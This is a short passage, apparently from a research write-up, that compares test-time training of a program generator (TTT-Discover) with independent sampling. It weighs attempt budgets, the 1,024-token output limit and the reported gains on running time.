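TTT-Discover had 400 times as many attempts per problem, enough to use some of them for training. The 1,024-token output limit may also matter, because it leaves the generator little room to reason before writing a program.

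The results agree where the methods are most alike. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained on the average reward without giving the generator earlier programs to build on, 50 steps improved the best running time by only 0.4% over independent sampling. Barnes tested the same kind of training and also found no clear benefit. Neither study gives a reason to prefer training over sampling when the budget is 64 attempts per problem. The results on the matrix program suggest that training is worthwhile with thousands of attempts, if it favours the top scores and the generator can build on its earlier programs.
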